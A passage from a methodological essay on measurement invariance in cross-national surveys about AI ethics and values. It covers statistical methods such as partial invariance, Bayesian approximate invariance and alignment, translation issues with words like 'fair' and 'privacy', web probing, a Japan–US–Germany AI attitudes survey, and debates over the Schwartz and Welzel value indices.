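where *b* is the level of the construct at which half of respondents agree, and *a* is how steeply agreement rises around that level. The slope *a* has much the same role as a loading, and a lower *b* corresponds to a higher intercept. Suppose *a* is 1 in both countries, but *b* is 0 in A and −0.5 in B. Among people whose concern is zero, 50% agree in A and 62% in B. If *a* also differs, the gap between equally concerned people will vary with their concern and may reverse. Questions with more than two answers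 have a cut-point, or threshold, between each pair of neighbouring answers, and factor models for ordered categories treat them in a similar way.

To test a question, the researcher fits one model in which its *a* and *b* are the same in both countries and another in which they can differ, then compares how well the two models fit. Other questions, called anchor items, must put the two countries on a common scale, and the result depends on choosing anchor items that are invariant.

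In the privacy example, the choice of anchor changes the conclusion. If a researcher uses the first two items as anchors, she finds that concern is equal in A and B and that answers to the third item are 0.6 too high in B. If she uses the third item as the anchor, with loadings of 0.8, she finds that concern is 0.75 higher in B and that answers to the first two items are 0.6 too low there. Both accounts reproduce the averages exactly. She may prefer the account with a single faulty item because it is simpler, or because she knows something about the translation, but she can't choose between them from the answers alone.

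Factor analysis has the same problem. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable, and discussed the need for at least some invariant items to set a common scale. Researchers often test each question using all the others as anchors, remove any that look faulty and repeat the tests. When many questions are faulty in the same direction, this can remove the sound ones.

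Matching people in the two countries on their total scores and then comparing their answers to each question can mislead, because the total includes any faulty questions. In the example, the third item inflates scores in B, so people in B would on average be less concerned than people in A with the same total. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that checks relying only on observed scores cannot in general establish either bias or its absence.

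For smaller surveys, researchers can instead add country to a single factor model as a possible direct influence on each answer:

*x*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*η* + *β*ᵢ*c* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *c* is 0 for people in A and 1 for people in B. *β*ᵢ is the difference between the two groups in the answers of equally concerned people, which is 0.6 for the third privacy item. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this approach requires fewer respondents than the multigroup analysis. But its standard form assumes equal loadings, so it can't test whether they are equal.

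### When full invariance fails

Leitgöb and colleagues observe that survey data rarely support full invariance. Discarding every comparison that fails the test would leave few comparisons, and statisticians have developed several methods for comparing groups under weaker assumptions.

**Partial invariance** is the oldest of these. The researcher keeps the loadings and intercepts equal across groups for some items, usually at least two, and lets the others differ. In the worked example, freeing the third intercept gives equal estimates of concern in both countries. This corrects only the estimated construct. The simple average of the three answers is still 3.2 in B, so a researcher who establishes partial invariance and then publishes raw scale averages is publishing uncorrected figures.

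The method assumes that the researcher has correctly identified the invariant items. Most researchers search for them by releasing whichever restriction would most improve the fit and repeating until the model is acceptable. Lai (2021) describes a case in which this search finds the right model 80% of the time and otherwise estimates a difference of 0.20 when the true difference is zero. The average estimate is then 0.04. An analyst who reports only the final model doesn't show readers the uncertainty about whether the search found the right one. The number of possible choices also grows quickly with the number of items and groups. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* gives the example of 21 items in 19 countries, which allow 380 separate violations of equal intercepts.

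**Bayesian approximate invariance** assumes that loadings and intercepts are probably very close across countries, rather than exactly equal. Before looking at the data, the researcher specifies a distribution for the differences between countries, centred on zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01, for example, means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The estimated difference can move away from zero only if the evidence in the data is strong enough.

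The approximate model suits a survey with many small differences that roughly cancel out. A few large differences distort the estimated averages, because the method pulls the unusual value towards the others and the others towards it. Muthén and Asparouhov (2013) demonstrated this in *BSEM Measurement Invariance Analysis* with ten simulated groups of 500 people and six items. They raised 14 of the 120 loadings and intercepts by 0.2, deliberately choosing a pattern that the method does not assume. The approximate model estimated the groups' averages and variances less accurately than a model that ignored the differences.

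The method was better at finding the altered values. With a prior variance of 0.01, it flagged each of the 14 in at least 93% of simulations, though it also flagged one unaltered loading in 52%. With a variance of 0.10, it flagged one of the altered intercepts in only 15%. Muthén and Asparouhov recommend using the Bayesian model to locate the differences, then fitting a second model in which only those values are free. The second model gave the most accurate results when they freed the correct 14 values. They did not test how well it performs when the Bayesian model flags some of the wrong values.

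**Alignment**, a method Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, is unrelated to AI alignment. It starts with the configural model, in which each country has its own loadings and intercepts, and then finds the average and variance of the construct in each country that make the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible overall. In *Multiple Group Alignment for Exploratory and Structural Equation Models*, Asparouhov and Muthén (2022) penalize each difference *d* between two countries by about √|*d*|, giving more weight to larger samples.

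The square root makes alignment favour one large difference over several moderate ones. In the worked example, assigning equal concern to A and B leaves intercept differences of 0, 0 and 0.6, with a total penalty of √0.6, or about 0.77. Attributing enough extra concern to B to raise every expected answer by 0.2 would change the differences to −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4 and increase the penalty to about 1.53, so alignment selects equal concern. Minimising the sum of squared differences would select the other solution, since 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24, which is less than 0.36.

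Alignment chooses the simplest pattern, which is right only if the true pattern is simple. If the first two items in B were the distorted ones, alignment would still identify the third as distorted. Asparouhov and Muthén show that the method can work when half of the loadings and intercepts differ, although a common rule of thumb requires less than 20%, and they argue that the percentage isn't what matters. The method fails when some other set of averages and variances would make the countries' measurements look more alike than they really are.

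Good fit can't show that alignment has estimated the averages correctly, because alignment only re-expresses the configural model and so always fits exactly as well. In simulations for *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2018), Marsh, Parker and colleagues nevertheless found that alignment recovered countries' averages more accurately than a full scalar model did, and its advantage was greater over partial invariance models chosen by a stepwise search.

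### The size of a difference, and small samples

Effect sizes for non-invariance measure how far a comparison is wrong, which fit indices do not. *Evaluation of Five Effect Size Measures of Measurement Non-Invariance for Continuous Outcomes* (Gunn, 2019) compares several. The basic idea is to calculate the answers that equally concerned people would give in each country and express the gap in points or standard deviations. For the unequal intercept in the worked example, the gap is 0.6 points on one item and 0.2 on the scale. An error of 0.2 would hardly matter if the observed difference between two countries were 1.5 points, but it would account for the entire difference if the observed difference were 0.2.

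Positive and negative gaps can cancel when averaged. If the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, and the intercepts are equal, people in A give higher answers than equally concerned people in B when concern is above zero, and lower answers when it is below zero. If concern is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is zero, but the average absolute gap is about 0.32 points. The average gap is relevant to comparing national averages, and the average absolute gap is relevant to comparing individuals.

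An effect size also needs a margin of error, particularly in a small survey. Suppose answers scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 1.5, and researchers know each person's true concern. With 100 respondents per country, the 95% margin on a difference between two intercepts would be about 0.4 points. A real difference of 0.3 would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. Since researchers actually estimate concern from the same answers, the margin will usually be wider. A non-significant result from such a survey is therefore weak evidence that the intercepts are equal.

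Fit indices depend less on sample size than chi-square does, but they still vary by chance, especially in small samples. Sokolov reports that the most widely used cutoffs were meant for groups of similar size with more than 300 people each, and the British sample has only 230. Most advice on minimum sample sizes comes from theory or simulated data. IEA (2026), which runs several international studies of education, examined the question using real questionnaire data from 70 scales and up to 65 education systems.

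Passing an invariance test is more informative if researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would change their conclusion, then check whether the margin of error excludes it. With 1,000 respondents per country, the margin in the idealised calculation falls to about 0.13 points. An estimated intercept difference of 0.05 would then be good evidence against a real difference of 0.3, but the same estimate from 100 respondents per country would not rule out a difference that large.

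## Why the same survey item can measure different things, and how survey design responds

A failed invariance test can show that a question about privacy works differently in Japan and Germany, but not why. Meitinger, Schmidt and Braun point out that the alignment method has the same limitation as standard factor models. Anyone who wants to fix the question needs to know the reason, because a bad translation calls for new wording, while a habit of choosing the midpoint calls for a different answer format.

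*Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) sorts the possible causes into three groups. Construct bias occurs when the construct only partly overlaps between cultures, or when the questions leave out part of what it includes in one of them. Method bias comes from the sample, the answer format or the way researchers carry out the survey. Item bias affects a single question. One example in the paper is the statement "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car", which doesn't apply to most students in developing countries.

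Invariance tests detect item bias most easily. They can miss method bias, which often shifts the answers to every question in the same direction, and construct bias if the survey has no questions about part of the construct. Survey designers therefore have to prevent much of this bias before they collect any data.

### Words for fairness and privacy

In *English*, the linguist Wierzbicka (2006) argues that "fair" has no equivalent in other languages. She says the word implies that people deal with one another voluntarily, under rules that apply to all of them, whereas "just" implies that someone has power over others, such as a ruler who punishes wrongdoers and compensates their victims. English speakers can therefore call a king just and a teacher fair, but would find it odd to call a teacher just. Polish speakers could well describe a teacher as *sprawiedliwy*, the closest Polish word to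 "just".

The French word *juste* is broader than "fair". When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of things that are not *juste*, they mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, as well as cheating at games and dividing a cake unequally. His English translator wrote "not fair", although English speakers would usually call lying wrong rather than unfair. If a survey asks whether an AI system should be *juste*, some French respondents may be thinking partly of honesty.

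After an economist used Wierzbicka's chapter to suggest that some cultures may lack the concept of fairness, the linguist Mark Liberman responded in Language Log's *No word for fair?*. He doubts that the lack of a one-to-one translation reveals much about how people think. "Fair" can also mean "considerable" or "mediocre", and English speakers don't confuse fairness with either. Swedish readers disagreed in the comments. One considered *rättvis* an exact match for "fair". Another pointed out that the related noun means "justice", so the translator of John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" had to translate "fairness" with a word closer to "reasonableness".

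Survey answers can be misleading even if Liberman is right. French and English speakers might care equally about equal treatment but answer differently because the French word has a broader meaning than the English one. Neither linguist bases their argument on survey answers, so the size of this effect in AI surveys is unknown.

In *Privacy in China*, Ollier-Malaterre (2023) describes interviews she conducted with ordinary people in Chengdu, Shanghai and Beijing in 2019. Her participants mostly understood privacy as protection from social judgement. They wanted to keep their income and purchases such as medicines and underwear private, mainly from relatives, colleagues and supervisors. A few mentioned companies, but none seemed to consider privacy from the government.

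Ollier-Malaterre relates this to two Chinese words. *Yǐnsī* (隐私), the standard translation of "privacy", means personal matters someone doesn't wish to disclose, while *yīnsī* (阴私) means a shameful secret. Her participants' idea of privacy was closer to the second. Farrall (2008), in *Global Privacy in Flux*, warns that Western publications often confuse the words because they leave out the tone marks. Survey respondents in China are unlikely to confuse them because they see different characters for each.

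Respondents might still understate their concern about privacy because of its association with shame. Ollier-Malaterre argues that if privacy means hiding something shameful, wanting it looks suspicious. This doesn't mean that Chinese people are indifferent to privacy. Some of her participants were unconcerned about the data they left online, while others avoided certain videos and comments altogether. She considers this range similar to findings elsewhere. Farrall adds that American scholars have not agreed on a definition of privacy either.

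According to Orito and Murata, Japanese has no word that corresponds precisely to "privacy", and many people use the English loanword, *puraibashii*, without clearly understanding it. But Adams, Murata and Orito (2009) explain in *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy* that Japanese privacy norms are much older than the loanword. Traditional houses had thin inner walls of paper and light wood, and people who overheard a quarrel were expected to behave as if they had not. Limits on sharing information also differ across cultures. Japanese people might tell significant private information to a stranger they would never meet again, because that person could do little harm with it.

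A question that uses the word *puraibashii* may therefore mostly measure reactions to a vague term. Asking whether a shop should be allowed to give a customer's purchase history to an insurer would measure privacy norms more directly. Mizutani, Dorsey and Moor (2004), in *The internet and Japanese conception of privacy*, likewise maintain that Japan's distinctive practices don't rule out shared ethical policies on information privacy. The question about the shop, however, covers only one of the many situations in which privacy matters.

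### Finding out how people read a question

In back-translation, one translator puts the questionnaire into the new language, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches plain mistakes, but the Japanese *puraibashii* will come back as "privacy" even if people understand it only vaguely, and the French *juste* may come back as "fair", as it did in the English edition of Piaget.

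Team translation, a more demanding method, has several translators draft versions independently, then discuss the differences with specialists in the subject and in survey design. A French team might decide that *juste* is too broad and ask instead whether the system "treats everyone equally". That wording is clearer, but it omits other parts of fairness, such as a right of appeal. The English question would also need the same change. Translators are unusually well educated, and may not notice what a word suggests to other people.

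Researchers can check this with cognitive interviews, in which respondents think aloud as they answer or explain afterwards what a term meant to them. The method can reveal misunderstandings that respondents don't notice. But interviews are expensive, and Behr, Braun and colleagues (2012), in *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, cite a project in seven countries that held at most ten interviews in three of them and at most twenty in another two. With samples that small, researchers can find that a misreading exists, but not whether it is more common in one country than another.

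Behr and colleagues instead put the follow-up questions into an online survey, a method called web probing. They wanted to explain a difference between countries in the 2004 International Social Survey Programme, which asked people to rate the importance of various rights in a democracy from 1 to 7. The average rating for five of the rights combined was similar in six countries, between 6.2 and 6.6. But the right to engage in civil disobedience averaged 3.8 to 4.1 in Canada, Denmark and the United States, compared with 5.0 to 5.5 in Germany, Hungary and Spain.

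In January 2011, 3,695 people in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Spain and the United States answered the same survey questions. After the question on civil disobedience, a random half explained why they had chosen their answer, and the rest said what they associated with the phrase. Americans and Canadians were the most likely to mention violence or destruction, which suggests that they were rating something different. Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards often complained that politicians were detached from the people and didn't listen, which could be a real reason to value civil disobedience more. So the gap between countries probably reflects differences in both meaning and opinion. The association with violence doesn't seem to explain Denmark's low average, because it was mainly North Americans who made it.

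An AI survey could use the same method by asking respondents what they had in mind when they rated "fairness". *Necessary but Insufficient (2017)* recommends combining such probes with invariance tests, and does so for questions about patriotism and nationalism. The tests identify questions that work differently across groups, and the probes suggest reasons for the differences.

Web probing also has weaknesses. Nobody can ask a respondent to clarify a two-word answer, and researchers have to translate and code the answers, which can shift their meaning again. The order of the probes may also matter. Meitinger, Braun and Behr (2018) examined how it affects respondents' motivation and the quality and content of their answers in *Sequence matters in web probing*. Even clear answers only identify the problem, so researchers still have to rewrite the question or limit the comparison.

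### Ideas that an imported list leaves out

A well-translated questionnaire can also omit part of what people care about. He and van de Vijver give the example of filial piety, the duty of children towards their parents. In most cultures it includes respect, care and love, but the Chinese concept also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility for parents. A questionnaire with items only on love and respect could work well in China and still miss much of what the term means there.

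The South African recommendations in Tidjon and Khomh's data refer to collective as well as individual privacy rights. A survey with questions only about a person's own data might still pass every invariance test in South Africa and Germany, because the tests apply only to the questions included. Researchers could then accurately compare concern about individual privacy in the two countries, but they would have no measure of concern about collective privacy.

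Decentering is one way to reduce this risk. Researchers in several cultures develop a questionnaire together and keep only the items that suit all of those cultures. International education surveys such as PISA mostly work this way. Decentering prevents one country's assumptions from dominating, but it also removes ideas that matter in only some of the countries, and collective privacy might be one of the first removed.

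In the convergence approach, researchers in each culture write their own questionnaire, then give all the questionnaires to people in every culture. He and van de Vijver describe a study in which Chinese and American respondents completed both a Western personality test and one developed in China. The Chinese test had a factor for interpersonal relatedness that the Western one lacked, while only the Western test covered openness. Translating just one of the tests would have missed one of these factors.

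For AI, researchers could ask people in each country what the makers of AI should respect, without showing them a list of principles, and write survey questions based on the answers. The main disadvantage is that the survey becomes long, because every respondent has to answer the questions from every country. Questions used in only one country avoid this problem but don't allow direct comparison. He and van de Vijver acknowledge that measuring a concept well in each culture can be incompatible with measuring it comparably across cultures. A researcher may have to compare only the shared parts of a concept and describe the others separately.

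### A survey in Japan, the United States and Germany

A study by Ikkatai, Hartwig and two colleagues, announced in a press release (Kanazawa University, 2022), illustrates several of these problems. In June 2021 the team surveyed 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany. A Japanese research company recruited the respondents online, matching each country's population by age, gender and location. The team checked the questionnaire by back-translation between Japanese and English and between English and German.

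Respondents read Hartwig and Ikkatai's four earlier scenarios, about a dead singer, customer service, autonomous weapons and crime prediction. They rated each project from 1 to 7 on the shortened scale's three questions, which cover ethics, tradition and whether policies and laws are sufficient. Higher ratings meant more concern. The team had chosen these questions using only Japanese and American data, so nobody had checked whether they were also the best choice for Germany.

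The team then used regression to compare countries, adjusting for age, gender, education, interest in science and technology, and score on a short AI quiz. The table lists the statistically significant differences in concern.

| Scenario | Ethics | Tradition | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Germany above US, both above Japan | Germany and US above Japan | None |
| Customer service | Germany above US | None | Japan above US |
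| Weapons | Japan above Germany, both above US | Japan above both others | Japan above both others |
| Crime prediction | US above both others | US above both others | US above Germany |

Most Japanese respondents chose the midpoint, 4, on all three questions about the singer, while American and German answers were spread fairly evenly across the scale. The midpoint was also the most common Japanese answer to every question about customer service and crime prediction. When Ikkatai and colleagues sorted all the answers into four clusters, only 9% of the Japanese answers fell into the most positive cluster and 20% into the most negative. They suggest this may reflect a Japanese tendency to choose the middle option.

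A tendency to choose 4 regardless of opinion would pull a country's average towards 4. Suppose two countries have the same opinions, with an average of 5.5, but in one of them 40% of people choose 4 whatever they think. That country's average will be 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.9, and its people will look less concerned. If the shared average were 2.5 instead, the same habit would raise that country's average to 3.1, and its people would look more concerned.

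This makes some of the Japanese results more credible than others. A habit of choosing the midpoint could help explain why Japan seemed less concerned than the other countries about the singer, if Japanese opinion was actually above 4. It could not explain why Japan was the most concerned about laws on autonomous weapons, where 7 was the most common Japanese answer. If anything, the habit would have made the gap between Japan and the other countries look smaller. The answers about weapons also show that Japanese respondents don't choose the midpoint regardless of the question, and some of those who chose it for the singer may have had no strong opinion.

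Ikkatai and colleagues reported no test of measurement invariance. Their regression adjusts for differences in who answered, such as age, but the remaining difference between countries combines real concern with response style and translation. They could have treated each person's four ratings of laws, one per scenario, as indicators of a general concern about AI law, then tested whether the loadings and intercepts were equal across countries. This test might still have missed a response style that affected all four ratings similarly.

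The question about laws has a further problem, because people in the three countries live under different laws. Ikkatai and colleagues suggest that more Germans considered the law sufficient because European regulation may be stricter. An equally worried American could reasonably answer differently. In the press release, Hartwig calls legal issues the most distinctive result and says they were clear in all three countries, but the ratings don't separate concern about AI from opinions of existing law.

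### Designs that reduce response styles

Researchers sometimes correct for response styles after the survey, for example by subtracting each person's average rating from their answers. This removes the effect of a habit of choosing high numbers, but it also removes real concern from anyone who is worried about everything. He and van de Vijver warn that such corrections can erase genuine differences between cultures. Changing the questions can avoid some of this guesswork.

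**Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of fictional people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. In a survey about privacy, one vignette might describe Anna, who occasionally wonders what an AI assistant records but uses it freely. Another might describe Maria, who refuses to have one in her home. Two respondents could then give these ratings of concern:

| | Anna | Maria | Self |
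|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second respondent | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Both respondents rate themselves at 4, but the first is more concerned than Anna and the second is as concerned as Anna. The researcher compares their positions relative to the vignettes instead of their raw ratings.

The comparison depends on two assumptions. Respondents must use the scale the same way for themselves as for Anna and Maria, and people in every country must agree on how concerned each character is. The second assumption raises the translation problem again. If refusing an AI assistant seems ordinary in one country and extreme in another, Maria does not represent the same level of concern in both. Vignettes are also of little use with someone who answers 4 to everything, because all three ratings are equal.

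**Forced choice** asks people to choose between items instead of rating them. Suppose one person rates privacy at 6 and fairness at 5, and another rates them at 4 and 3. If a survey asks which matters more, both choose privacy, and neither can choose a midpoint or agree with everything. Carroll and colleagues' experiment has the same advantage because it asked participants to choose between AI systems.

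Forced choice shows only relative priorities. Someone who cares deeply about both privacy and fairness can give the same answers as someone who cares little about either, so the method can't show which country is more concerned about AI overall. It also complicates factor analysis. If respondents rank *k* principles, each person's scores add up to the same total, so a higher score for one principle requires a lower score for another. With equal variances, the average correlation between the scores must be −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five principles, even if people who value one principle tend to value the others. The answers still depend on how people interpret the words "privacy" and "fairness".

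### What people think of when they read "AI"

Respondents may understand every word in a question and still have different things in mind. For *Using Web Probing to Elucidate Respondents' Understanding of 'Minorities'* (2019), Braun, Behr and colleagues asked people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain how important it is for governments to protect minorities' rights, then asked which minorities they had thought of. The groups they named differed slightly between countries, so their ratings were partly about different people.

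The term "AI" could cause a larger problem because it refers to many different technologies. Ikkatai and colleagues cite research in which Japanese respondents often associated the word "robot" with a humanoid that can communicate, while Germans thought of industry. Two equally cautious people might answer a question about "AI" differently if one pictured a chatbot and the other a weapon. Exposure to AI also differs within countries. In the 2021 survey, people who scored higher on the AI quiz were more concerned about laws in all four scenarios. They may have understood the risks better, as Ikkatai and colleagues suggest, or they may have pictured different systems.

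Describing a specific use of AI narrows what people might picture. The table of results suggests how much this matters, since concern about weapons was highest in Japan, concern about crime prediction was highest in the United States, and concern about the ethics of recreating the singer was highest in Germany. A single question about "AI" might have produced any of these rankings, depending on which use people pictured.

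Scenarios have local associations too. In 2019, Japanese television broadcast a new song by an AI recreation of Misora Hibari, a famous singer who had died thirty years earlier. Many Japanese respondents probably knew of it, and Ikkatai and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may have reduced their concern. The weapons scenario may have reminded them that Japan's constitution renounces war. Researchers should include several scenarios and, because even these can't represent AI as a whole, report the results for each.

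The meaning of a question can also change within a few years. The quiz asked what AI could do at the time and marked "develops software on its own" as wrong. AI agents now do this routinely, so the same answer key would now mark well-informed respondents wrong.

### Who answers the survey

Even if a question works the same way in two countries, the people who answer it may not represent those countries. Many cross-cultural studies compare university students, but He and van de Vijver point out that enrolment rates and the quality of education vary between countries, so students are a more select group in some places than others. Online panels have a similar problem, since people who sign up for them may use more technology than the rest of the population. Invariance tests can't detect this, because a group of unusually enthusiastic AI users can interpret every question as the rest of the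 country does and still have different opinions.

Researchers can set quotas or weight the answers to match the population. Suppose graduates in a country have an average concern of 5 and everyone else averages 4. If graduates make up 60% of the panel but 20% of the population, the panel's average will be 4.6 when the true average is 4.2. Weighting by education corrects this only if the graduates on the panel have the same opinions as graduates in general. If people on the panel use AI more than others with the same education, the weighted average will still be wrong.

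Random samples of the whole population avoid most self-selection, although some people invited will always refuse. They are also expensive and not available everywhere. When Behr and colleagues ran their survey in 2011, only one of their six countries, the United States, had a web panel recruited by random sampling. The researchers instead used volunteer panels with quotas for age, gender and education, and asked about political interest and left–right position to check for other imbalances. Researchers running AI surveys could similarly ask how often people use AI and which systems they use, then check whether differences between countries remain among people with similar experience.

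## What tests of general value surveys found, and the dispute over invariance

Few AI surveys have both random samples and several questions for each construct. The European Social Survey has had both since 2002, and researchers have often tested its questions about values for invariance. They have also tested the World Values Survey, which covers a wider range of countries, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to study moral judgement. In most of these tests, invariance failed at some level, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

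### Schwartz's values in Europe

Every two years, the European Social Survey gives people 21 short descriptions of a person, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much the person is like them. The descriptions are indicators of ten values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values far apart, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict.

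Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, tested the scale on 39,596 people in 20 countries. In every country, at least two pairs of the ten values correlated too strongly to be modeled as separate values, which left between five and eight distinct values per country. For the joint analysis, Davidov and colleagues merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values. They also allowed four items to load on more than one value.

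| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | .91 | .01 |
| Metric | .91 | .01 |
| Scalar | .82 | .02 |

They accepted metric invariance and rejected scalar invariance, so researchers could compare how values relate to age or voting across the 20 countries, but not the average levels of those values. The two fit indices led to different conclusions about the scalar model. RMSEA was far below the usual limit, so a researcher who looked only at that index would have accepted the model.

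Schwartz's theory can accommodate most of this merging, because he regards the values as a continuum, like colours, with somewhat arbitrary boundaries. Of the 61 pairs that had to be merged in single countries, 59 were neighbours on the circle. The merging may also be partly due to the survey having only two items for most values. But a researcher using this seven-value model can compare Danes and Spaniards only on power and achievement together, not on power alone.

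Averages were comparable in some smaller sets of countries. Davidov and colleagues obtained an acceptable fit for Denmark and Spain after letting five intercepts differ. In this model, Spaniards rated the importance of security 0.91 points higher than Danes did, and that of power and achievement 0.42 points higher. Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher. The other four values differed by 0.12 points or less.

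The results for pairs of countries seem inconsistent. All seven values were comparable between Denmark and Spain and between Denmark and Belgium, but only five were comparable between Belgium and Spain. Hedonism, one of the two exceptions, has just two items. If both items have the same intercepts in Denmark as in Spain and Belgium, they must also have the same intercepts in Belgium as in Spain. The likely explanation is that the tests allow small differences, and two small differences can add up to one that is too large.

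Comparisons over time within a country are easier. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found scalar invariance between the survey's first two rounds in each of 19 countries. A researcher could therefore say whether security had become more important in Greece, for example, but not whether it was more important there than in Sweden. This makes sense if much of the distortion comes from translation or from habits of answering, which change little in two years.

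Schwartz and his collaborators later divided the circle into 19 narrower values and wrote a new questionnaire with more items for each. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues tested it in eight countries in 2014 and found metric invariance for almost all values and countries, and scalar invariance for most values in subsets of the countries. Its scores were clearly more comparable than those from the 21-item version, but researchers still couldn't compare every average across all the countries.

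### Emancipative values in the World Values Survey

The political scientist Christian Welzel built an index of "emancipative values" from the World Values Survey. It averages four components:

- autonomy, meaning a preference for independence and imagination over obedience in children
- equality between women and men
- choice, meaning acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- voice, meaning support for free speech and for people having a say in decisions

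Alemán and Woods (2016) tested value orientations from the same survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study of how closely language models match Europeans' values, reports that Alemán and Woods found the orientations lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This failure is more serious than the one in Schwartz's scale, because without configural invariance the items don't group together in the same way across populations, and correcting the intercepts would not help.

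Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar experience with an earlier index of self-expression values. He and Hermann Dülmer could not get their models to converge, meaning the software never reached a solution. Rudnev attributes this to the amount of non-invariance. Models can fail to converge for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence of non-invariance than a model that converges but fits badly.

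Boris Sokolov, whose simulations showed how unreliable fit indices can be, also tested Welzel's index in *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018). He found that the index was not invariant across countries or across the ten cultural zones into which Welzel groups them. He also found that it mixes several dimensions, which relate differently to political outcomes such as democracy.

A seminar presentation at a Russian research laboratory, LCSR (2015), shows why the mixing matters. In its example, a person scores 0.5 on autonomy, 0.66 on equality, 0.77 on choice and 0.83 on voice, for an average of 0.69. Someone with these scores in the reverse order would have the same average, despite caring most about autonomy and least about voice. If one profile is common in one country and the other in another, the two countries can have equal scores even though their values differ.

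The choice component did better than the whole index. Using a Bayesian approximate model, Sokolov concluded that researchers can validly measure and compare it across countries. Its three questions are all about whether a private decision is justifiable, so they have much more in common than the index's four components do.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory originally proposed five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a short version of the theory's questionnaire in 27 countries and found little support for the five-factor structure.

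The questionnaire may also work differently for groups within one country. In mostly White American samples, conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Davis and colleagues (2016) found a weaker relationship among Black Americans. The relationship could really be weaker, since many Black Americans are both religious and Democratic voters, or the questions could work differently in the two groups. A weaker correlation can't show which explanation is right.

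Atari and colleagues (2023) revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. They replaced the fairness foundation with two foundations, equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). In a study of 3,902 people from 19 populations, they used alignment along with other methods and concluded that the new version worked well across cultures.

The split suggests one reason fairness scores are hard to compare. Someone who wants equal pay for everyone and someone who wants the best workers to earn the most could both say fairness is very important to them. A country's average on a general fairness question doesn't show how many people hold each view.

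### Similar countries and narrow questions

In these studies, loadings were equal across countries more often than intercepts were, and the World Values Survey results suggest that both are more likely to be equal among similar countries. But researchers tested the instruments in different sets of countries. The European Social Survey covers Europe and Israel, so Schwartz's values may have a better record because of the countries tested as much as the questionnaire.

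Similarity between countries also doesn't reliably predict which comparisons will fail. Among Belgium, Denmark and Spain, only the Belgian–Spanish comparison failed for hedonism, and nothing obvious about the three countries explains why. Narrower content also seems to make measures more comparable. Schwartz's 19 refined values were more comparable than the original ten, and the choice component was more comparable than the index that contains it, even though both covered the same varied countries.

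### Whether the answer scale causes the failures

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues interpret these results differently. In *Non-invariance?* (2021), they argue that much non-invariance is a mathematical effect of answer scales with fixed endpoints. When a country's average is close to the top of the scale, answers have little room to vary, which changes how strongly they correlate. This would happen in any culture, so in their view a failed test doesn't show that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

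The item response model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every country, a person's probability of accepting divorce is 1/(1 + e^(−*η*)), where *η* is how permissive the person is. In a country where most people are near *η* = 0, a rise from −0.5 to 0.5 increases acceptance from 38% to 62%. In a more permissive country where most people are near *η* = 3, a rise from 2.5 to 3.5 increases it only from 92% to 97%. A standard factor model, which fits a straight line in each country, would give a loading about five times as large in the first country.

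Yet equally permissive people answer the same way in both countries, so the question meets the definition of invariance exactly. The test fails because it fits straight lines to a curve. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) make a related point in their reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They say Welzel and colleagues ignore factor models for ordered answer categories, which can recover strong relationships between items even when averages are near the end of the scale.

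Meuleman and colleagues seem right that this is a reason to use a better model rather than to stop testing. But even a better model has limits. If 99% of a sample of 1,000 people accept divorce, only ten people differ from the rest, which is too few for any model to show much about how that question relates to other questions.

The argument does weaken some earlier findings. Davidov and colleagues fitted a linear model to six-point answers, so the scale's endpoints could have caused some of the unequal intercepts in their data. They cite simulations in which treating skewed answers this way made little difference to the conclusions, but the simulations may not cover averages as extreme as some in the World Values Survey.

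Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, respond that they have demonstrated by mathematical proof and with data that different averages can produce non-invariance. They say their main target is the standard form of multigroup factor analysis. The proof shows that this can happen, but it can't show that it happened in a particular survey. People's explanations of their answers on civil disobedience, for instance, pointed to a real difference in meaning between North America and several European countries.

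### Whether values form an index

Welzel and colleagues also argue that emancipative values are a formative index, so a factor model, which assumes that the components correlate, is the wrong test. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for this view and doesn't discuss how much harder it makes validation. Sokolov, too, offers evidence that emancipative values are better understood as a reflective construct.

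Even if Welzel is right, the components need to be comparable. A researcher can measure alcohol consumption by adding up glasses of beer, wine and spirits, whether or not people who drink beer also drink wine. But if a glass of wine is twice as large in one country, the totals will be misleading. Similarly, an index of emancipative values can't correct for a question about obedience that sounds harsher in one language than in another.

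### Whether prediction can replace invariance

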